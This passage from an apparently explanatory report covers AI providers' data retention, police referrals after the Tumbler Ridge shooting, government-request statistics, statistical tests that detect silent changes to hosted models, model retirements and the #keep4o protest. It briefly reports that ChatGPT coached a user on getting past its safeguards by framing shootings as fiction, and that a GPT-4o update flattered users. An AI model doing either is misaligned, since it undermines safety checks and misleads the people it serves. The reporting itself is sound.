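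Anthropic won one of the two rulings and lost the other. Lin set aside the designation under the 2010 law and blocked the government from enforcing the wider bans. An appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which began with a challenge to her preliminary order, was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The designation under the 2018 law stands, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and exclude it from defence work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear that case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition, in which Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*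 that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Congress could also intervene. A defence bill before it in July would ban designating American companies as supply chain risks for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's report from Lin's courtroom.

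## What providers' disclosures show about what they see

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on reports to the authorities and demands from governments, which show some of what the contracts leave out. The companies choose most of what they disclose, though courts and police have sometimes revealed facts that the companies left out or wanted to keep private.

### What a provider records and keeps

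Police can ask OpenAI for two kinds of information about a ChatGPT user. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI defines *content* as the text and files that go into or come out of its services. *Non-content data* includes the user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history. When an assistant searches the web or runs code for someone, the provider's systems also handle the search terms, the code and the results.

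How long the provider keeps the text depends on the type of account. The table gives OpenAI's standard rules as of late 2025, which have exceptions for legal obligations and security.

| Account | How long OpenAI keeps the text | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT account | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | As long as the customer's administrator chooses, then up to 30 days | No, unless the customer opts in |
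| API | Up to 30 days, to detect abuse | No, unless the customer opts in |
| API with zero data retention | Not after the reply, with a few exceptions | No |

Under *zero data retention*, OpenAI keeps no archive for approved business customers but continues to monitor their use live. It still scans the images they upload for child sexual abuse material and keeps any match for a person to review. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement and keeps the scores its filters produce. Hiding the text from the provider while the model processes it would take special hardware or cryptography.

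In August 2025, Anthropic changed its rules for consumers. It now keeps chats for up to five years if the user lets it train on them, and for 30 days otherwise. If a filter flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the filter's score for seven, so it may still have a flagged chat after the user deletes it.

People can also ask for their own records. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists about 1.63 million access requests and 752,000 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024. The company fulfilled nearly all of them.

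But a court can make a provider keep what it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall were deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered personal accounts and ordinary API customers, so hundreds of millions of people with no part in the lawsuit could no longer have a chat erased. One of them asked to intervene, calling the order mass surveillance, and Wang refused.

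The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention, so it most affected the users with the least bargaining power. OpenAI objected, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end it, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended as of 26 September, except for some accounts that the newspapers had singled out. OpenAI resumed its usual deletions but had to keep the logs it had already set aside. In a separate dispute in the same litigation, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed that order in January 2026.

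### From an automatic flag to a police report

Suppose a novelist spends several weeks asking ChatGPT how a character might carry out a shooting. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems check conversations first. They include filters (classifiers), reasoning models, blocklists and *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. These systems could easily flag the novelist's questions because the wording is much the same as a real attacker's.

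A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and looks for any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or escalate the case for a more detailed review. If OpenAI decides the violation justifies a ban, it aims to cut off the user immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal to the company.

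Most cases end there. If reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, a smaller group investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it concludes that a user poses an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a date.

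Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but that isn't the error rate for all bans, because there were fewer than four appeals for every hundred bans. People who think their ban was a mistake are more likely to appeal than a spammer with many accounts, who may just open new ones. The total also includes bans for using Claude from an unsupported country, so it is a poor measure of how many people Anthropic caught doing something dangerous.

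For the last step, OpenAI has given one number, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company did not break the figure down by country, give an earlier quarter for comparison, or say how many referrals led to an arrest. Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks and had no published threshold for doing so, according to the consultant Brinsa (2026) in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*.

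### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's referral rules became a public issue after it did not report a user to the police. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company. In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning".

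On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. After the shooter's name became public, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

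People disagree about what happened inside OpenAI in June 2025. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by a law firm critical of the company, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. British Columbia goes further in a lawsuit it filed in California in September, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the claim. The province also alleges that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", which would be hard to prove even with every document available.

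O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months" before the letter of 26 February, so the change seems to have come after the ban but before the shooting. She added that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June. She did not mention reviewing accounts closed under the old criteria, although reviewing this one again might have led to a referral in time. After the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police.

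OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, and fought to keep it sealed in the lawsuits brought by the province and the victims' families. On 3 December a US district judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered its release on 8 December, except for exchanges about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs matter because they record ChatGPT's behaviour as well as the shooter's. *Mother Jones* had reported that ChatGPT gave her instructions for getting around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction.

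Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, the privacy of users' chats will depend more on OpenAI's own policy than many users probably assume.

### For and against watching for violence

The best evidence for monitoring comes from cases in which a referral led police to someone dangerous. A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May 2026, federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which cites USA Today. Officers found that he had also been harassing the woman by phone and online, and she had saved screenshots. He pleaded guilty to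 three charges in August and received eight years' probation. The screenshots make this a strong case, because the police didn't have to rely on the chats alone. Monitoring also catches organized abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025. Nobody could have done any of this if the users had run models on their own machines.

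A second referral is harder to judge. Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. An officer in the Florida case also described receiving only the user's side. OpenAI controls the record of the replies and has an interest in what they show. Without them, investigators can't tell whether the chatbot discouraged a plan, went along with it or proposed part of it.

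Mistakes are also likely because real attackers are so rare. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 1,200 people, is planning an attack. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else would flag 1,188 attackers and about 1.2 million innocent people. If reviewers then cleared 99.9% of the innocent people and none of the attackers, about half of the referrals to police would still be of innocent people. These rates are invented, and OpenAI's real ones could be much better or worse. OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could cause a young person "distress" if officers turned up unannounced.

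Critics of monitoring also worry that people in trouble will stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it may lead to a visit from the police. And someone careful enough to hide a plan can use an open-weight model instead.

British Columbia complains that OpenAI did too little with what it saw, while privacy advocates fear that providers will do too much. Both objections concern a decision that a foreign company made by its own criteria, which it could change without asking anyone. The lawsuits now give OpenAI a reason to refer more people to the police, since it is being sued for failing to report someone and faces relatively little risk from mistaken referrals.

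### What a provider can learn from everyone at once

A provider can also study conversations in bulk. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. The system then groups summaries on similar subjects into clusters, and another model writes a title and description for each. Clio drops clusters with too few separate accounts, since a subject that only a few people discuss might identify them. Analysts can browse the remaining clusters, from broad themes to narrow ones, without reading the chats.

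In a test on artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio identified the right subject 94% of the time. The researchers also ran it on a million real conversations with Claude. Coding was the most common use, and building web and mobile apps alone made up more than 10% of conversations. Clio also found networks of accounts sending near-identical prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked suspicious. The researchers estimated that Clio cost about $50 per 100,000 conversations, so sorting a billion would cost around $500,000, which is very little for a large company.

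OpenAI has done similar work. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on a large sample of messages and found that the share unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year. For some users, they also linked usage to education and occupation, under controls that let the researchers see only results for groups.

The public has good reason to want the information in these studies. But Anthropic chose the privacy protections in Clio, and the same method would work just as well for sorting people by political opinion or by their complaints about an employer. This is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described, and cost no longer limits it. No one can collect comparable information about people who run open-weight models themselves, which protects them but also means researchers know much less about what they do.

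### Requests from governments

Under OpenAI's policy, adopted in January 2026, US authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to get content. A subpoena or court order is enough for non-content data. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, the company may disclose data without any of these. Police can also have OpenAI preserve an account's data for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek the required document. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses data, unless notice would be illegal, dangerous or counterproductive.

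The number of requests has grown quickly. The figures come from the reports OpenAI has published since 2024 and from its *Trust & transparency*. The last column shows the total of the two types of request divided by the approximate number of weekly ChatGPT users in each period.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Weekly users | Requests per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
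| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 300 million | 23 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 800 million | 37 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 900 million | 85 |

Requests rose about elevenfold while users tripled. Most of the difference comes from the latest period, when requests rose by more than 150% in six months and users by about an eighth. Police may have learned that chat logs make useful evidence, or people may be telling ChatGPT more than they used to. Investigations also lag behind use, so some of the 2026 requests probably concern chats from 2025.

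The totals are still tiny next to the number of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or roughly one for every ten million weekly users. It disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, 146 of the 224 non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. The report doesn't separate requests OpenAI refused from those for which it had no data.

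Anthropic reported even fewer requests than OpenAI. It reported none for the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported two content requests covering eight accounts and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests and provided data for seven. Anthropic had far fewer consumer users than OpenAI, which may explain most of the gap.

Neither company includes national security orders in these tables. US law lets companies report those orders only in broad ranges, and OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249. The true number could be anywhere from zero to nearly as many as the 299 ordinary requests in the table. Anthropic's most recent range, 0 to 99, is for 2024, because it publishes these figures a year late.

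Civil cases are missing too. Under rules OpenAI (2026) published in April, someone in a divorce or contract dispute can subpoena another person's chats through one of two California courts, or with an out-of-state subpoena that a California court has accepted. OpenAI may object if the requester hasn't first tried to get the chats from the other side. Apple's transparency report covers requests from private parties in the United States, so such requests can be counted.

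The largest omission from the government-request tables is what OpenAI reports without being asked. In the first half of 2026 it made 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, about 160 times the number of government requests it received, including emergency requests. OpenAI explained in an earlier report that these can include information about the user and that the centre passes them to the police. US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and OpenAI sometimes files several reports about one person. The tables also leave out the 200 referrals over violence, which were all made in a single quarter. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the US government when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls in the summer.

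A provider's own numbers are fairly reliable as a minimum. OpenAI has little reason to invent warrants, so governments almost certainly made at least 146 demands for content in the first half of 2026. The numbers are much weaker evidence that nothing else happened, and they can't show whether the company refers similar users in the same way or how often it is wrong. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including error rates or referral counts by country. European law removes some of the company's discretion over what to disclose by requiring reports in a standard format, such as OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*.

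An outside investigator can ask for the underlying documents. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce them for an investigation related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In October the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

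## Tests and user studies of changes to hosted models

Customers may not notice when a provider changes a hosted model, because the model's name and the address their software connects to can stay the same. A language model's replies also vary from one request to the next, so a customer can't tell from one worse answer whether the provider has changed anything. Several research groups have built statistical tests that distinguish changes by the provider from this variation, and some have run them on live endpoints for weeks or months.

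### How a model changes under the same name

A provider can change a hosted model's behaviour by pointing an alias at a new version, adjusting its router, quantising the weights or training them further. It can also rewrite the *system prompt*, its standing instructions to the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds causes that have little to do with the model, such as new software for running it, a different type of chip, or a cache.

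Some of these changes happen without the provider's intent or knowledge. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. In the same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks before the company found them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

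### Comparing an endpoint with the published weights

If a developer has published a model's weights, an auditor can run a copy and compare its replies with those from a provider's endpoint. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats this comparison as a *two-sample test*, a standard statistical method for judging whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

The auditor chooses some prompts and draws several replies to each, both from the endpoint and from the reference copy. The next step is to measure how similar the replies are. Gao and colleagues line up two replies and count the positions at which they have the same token or character. From these counts they compute a distance called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). In words, it is the average similarity between two reference replies, plus the average similarity between two endpoint replies,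 minus twice the average similarity between a reference reply and an endpoint reply:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

P is the reference model and Q is the endpoint. E means the average, k is the similarity of a pair of replies, p and p′ are two separate replies from P, and q and q′ are two from Q. If P and Q are the same model, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If the endpoint runs something else, a reply from P and a reply from Q will usually match less often than two replies from the same source, and the MMD rises above zero.

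Suppose the auditor asks for a fruit, a colour and an animal, four times from each source.

| Reference copy | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| apple, red, dog | plum, blue, dog |
| apple, red, cat | plum, blue, cat |
| apple, green, dog | plum, green, dog |
| pear, red, dog | pear, blue, dog |

Two reference replies share 1.5 words on average, and so do two endpoint replies. A reference reply and an endpoint reply share only 0.75 on average. The MMD is therefore 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

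That could still be luck. To check, the auditor ignores where the replies came from, divides all eight into two groups of four in every possible way, and computes the MMD for each division. There are 35 divisions, and only the original one gives a value as high as 1.5. If the two sources were the same, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 35 tests, or 3% of the time. Eight replies can never give stronger evidence than that, so a real audit needs more.

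Gao and colleagues' test used ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts. In simulations on models they altered themselves, for example by quantising them or adding a hidden watermark to the text, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

An audit in the summer of 2024 covered 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed, meaning that their replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights.

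| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together.ai | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Some gaps were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was about as far from the published weights as those weights are from another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only Fireworks and Together had disclosed techniques that could alter the replies. The paper discloses that one of its researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test, since each audit cost less than a dollar. The figures are more than two years old, so they are poor evidence of what these companies serve today.

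Only the developer of a closed model has a reference copy, so outsiders can compare the endpoint's replies only with its earlier ones. For example, they can find out that the model has changed since March, but not whether it was the advertised model in March. Cryptographic proofs of which model ran could let them check this, but only if the provider agreed to produce them.

### Watching endpoints every hour

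Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that running Gao's test every hour on one endpoint would cost about $146 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while their own method would cost 14 cents. They send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs return *log probabilities* along with the token. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its leading candidates for that position, and they contain far more information than the token alone.

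The values fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, because servers process many customers' requests together and the mix affects the arithmetic. The researchers average each candidate's value over a batch of requests, repeat this for a later batch, and take the mean gap between the two sets of averages. They then shuffle the requests between batches to estimate how likely such a gap is to arise by chance, as in Gao's test. One token is enough because most changes to a model affect nearly all of its weights. In trials on five small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

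Chauvin and colleagues then sampled 189 endpoints of ten providers hourly for more than four months. They counted a change only when the difference between one day's replies and the next day's rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed small changes. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

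The 34 out of 37 partly reflects which endpoints they watched, since about four fifths belonged to companies that host open-weight models. But those companies' endpoints also changed more often, averaging roughly one change per endpoint per year, against one every four years at OpenAI, xAI and Azure combined. A customer who needs an open-weight model to stay the same therefore has to run it on rented or owned machines, or keep checking the host for changes.

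The one-token method works only where the API returns log probabilities. This was true of 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Providers can also make the method harder to use. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, for endpoints that return only text. It uses *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its top candidate and so give the same reply every time. The researchers sent short random prompts three times each at this setting and kept those that produced more than one reply. On these prompts, two candidates are almost exactly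 tied, and tiny fluctuations on the server decide which one the model picks. Even a very small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so one of the two replies stops appearing.

They used this method to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched an entry in Together's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Together had announced the switch, but software that requested the old model kept working and received replies from the new one.

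This test also depends on the provider. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and requests that include the setting now fail. Nobody can run the test in its original form on Claude through that version.

A dishonest provider might go further by learning to recognise test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to work against such a provider. It sends 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations to the endpoint, once each. It also draws 100 replies to each prompt from a reference copy of the model, and scores every reply by how unlikely its words are under the reference model. If the endpoint's reply is more unlikely than 37 of the 100 reference replies, its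 rank is 0.37. When the endpoint runs the same model, these ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. When it runs a different one, they bunch up, often near 1, and a standard statistical test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

This test beat Gao's on all three models that Zhu and colleagues had compressed to 4 bits per weight, but neither did well at 8 bits. The researchers did not check whether their ordinary prompts would escape a provider's notice.

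### Why a detected change may be harmless

All these tests measure whether replies differ, not whether they got worse. When Zhu and colleagues ran Gao's test on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, the test detected a difference every time. They traced this to a single missing space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, the detection rate fell to 21%. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much replies differed and how much scores differed on a set of programming problems.

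Hardware can also cause these changes. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. When they monitored Kimi K2, an open-weight model, in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint registered a change, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, showed none. DeepInfra's customers may have been satisfied with the quality, but they would have found it hard to reproduce a result.

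An early dispute involved the same distinction. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had shifted substantially within months. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the researchers had compared versions that OpenAI openly offered as different, but many readers took the findings as proof that OpenAI was quietly making its models worse. Critics also objected that some of the measures counted a change of format as a loss of ability, for instance by failing code because the newer version had put formatting marks around it.

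Even a harmless change to a hosted model can spoil a scientific result that depends on it. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, require papers that depend on hosted models to include a small set of checks that readers can rerun later. It also asks providers to publish machine-readable changelogs.

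### Notice before a model is retired

In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and three months for specialised variants. It may retire "preview" models with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. It may also sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

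Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and every retirement date it announced in 2026 came 60 to 62 days after the notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was about a year old when Anthropic gave notice on 30 September, and requests to it began to fail on 30 November. Two months is not long for a hospital that has to test a replacement before doctors use it. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Bedrock, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages on Google Cloud, so a customer may be able to keep a closed model a little longer by changing hosts.

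When a provider retires a hosted model, customers also lose the versions they fine-tuned from it. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It is also closing self-service fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to train new versions.

Companies retire models mainly because of the cost of running them. Anthropic says it needs the capacity for new releases, and adds in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that the cost of keeping old models available rises roughly in line with their number. OpenAI cites declining use of older models and the arrival of "safer and more capable" ones. These are ordinary business reasons, and a company that had to serve every model forever would have fewer chips for the ones most customers want.

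Anthropic concedes that retiring a model hurts people who value it and researchers who need it for comparison. It also lists risks to safety and possibly to the models' welfare. It has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, is still available to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models. It could bring back a model it has preserved, but it decides whether to do so and who gets access.

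### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of users objecting to a change involves GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces what happened to it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI then rolled the update back, but the model's name on the menu stayed the same throughout. Developers could avoid such updates by choosing a dated snapshot in the API, but ordinary users of the app could not.

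On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model from the menu for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to switch and preferred the old model's conversational style. As with Anthropic's reversal over degraded responses, complaints changed a provider's policy.

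It did not last. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. The company presented this routing as a safety measure, and it had also credited GPT-5 with reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February, giving users of the app about two weeks' notice. Developers who used the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" in the API had received three months' notice.

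That alias was the only way to reach the later version of GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated snapshot, but by August 2026 the newest GPT-4o snapshot was still the one from November 2024.

### What the protesters wanted

Two researchers have analysed the #keep4o posts on X. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts in English from 381 accounts, covering the first nine days, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people coded every post, and their codes agreed closely. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as a creative business built around it. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's ten codes.

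Lai also argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Posts with words like "forced" or "imposed" used the language of rights 52% of the time, compared with about 15% for other posts. However, the 52% figure is based on only 31 posts. Saying that a company forced something on you is also close to complaining about your rights, so the overlap is weak evidence for Lai's claim.

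Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to sort them by written definitions. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Among these, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count under two reasons.

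Nearly half of the classifiable posts made a demand. The most common, in 46% of these posts, was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, while 42% asked it to restore or keep access. Another category, long-term preservation or independent use, which includes publishing the weights, appeared in 3.5%. Most protesters who made demands wanted OpenAI to use its power over the model differently rather than give them the model.

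The automated coding needs some caution because Wu has so far checked it only for reasons, not for demands. In that check of 200 posts, one human coder's agreement with the majority of five models ranged from moderate to good for the main categories. Both studies also have a selection problem, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post under #keep4o. Wu's 6,270 accounts amount to fewer than one per 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users at the time. The studies describe what committed protesters said, but can't show how many users felt a loss or how severe it was.

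### Whether later models were less empathetic

Many protesters said the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and the reasoning model o4-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. Each model completed every conversation five times, and another language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

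| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences on the other two measures were not. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. They say that GPT-4o sometimes missed a crisis, and that its successors are more alert but sometimes say too much.

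The crisis scores are a good argument for OpenAI's decision to move vulnerable people off GPT-4o, but the empathy result doesn't show that the protesters were wrong. All three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, which left little room to detect a difference. GPT-5-mini is one of the smaller models of its generation, and many protesters may have been comparing GPT-4o with a different one. The scripted conversations also had no shared history. Nearly a third of the posts in Wu's sample that gave reasons were about style or quality, which a model can lose while still acknowledging a user's feelings. A fairer test would have long-standing users compare the last version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with its replacement, without knowing which was which. Only OpenAI could arrange that now, because it has withdrawn that version and never offered it as a dated snapshot.

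## Cases of companies cutting off those who built on them

A business that builds on another company's platform can lose its whole product if it is cut off, whereas ChatGPT users lost only one model when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Technology companies were cutting off customers and developers long before chatbots, and AI providers have been doing so since at least 2025. The cases differ in the reason given, the amount of notice, the chance to appeal or sue, and whether those who lost access had an alternative.

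### Unlicensed books and violent posts

In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from its customers' Kindles without warning. The seller had no US rights to the books, and the rights holder had complained. Amazon also stopped the sales and refunded the buyers. Customers could buy a licensed edition, but Justin Gawronski, a student who had made notes on *1984* for school, was left with notes that referred to passages in the deleted copy.

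Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, apologised within days and called the deletion "stupid". Gawronski sued, and Amazon settled that autumn. It paid $150,000 in legal fees and made a binding promise not to delete books from any US customer's Kindle again, except in cases such as court orders, unpaid bills and malicious software. It also offered to restore the books along with customers' notes.

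Amazon controlled the software on the Kindles its customers owned. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine could be in the same position if they use an app that its maker can update or disable remotely.

On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's account the following night. AWS said that Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence, and listed 98 examples. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found that the contract allowed immediate suspension and that Parler hadn't denied breaking AWS's rules.

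Parler was offline for five weeks before it returned with a smaller host, although cloud hosting has many sellers. Apple and Google had already removed its app from their stores, and its chief executive said that other suppliers were abandoning it too. A customer can lose all its alternatives at once if every supplier objects to the same thing.

### Rival apps and the price of data

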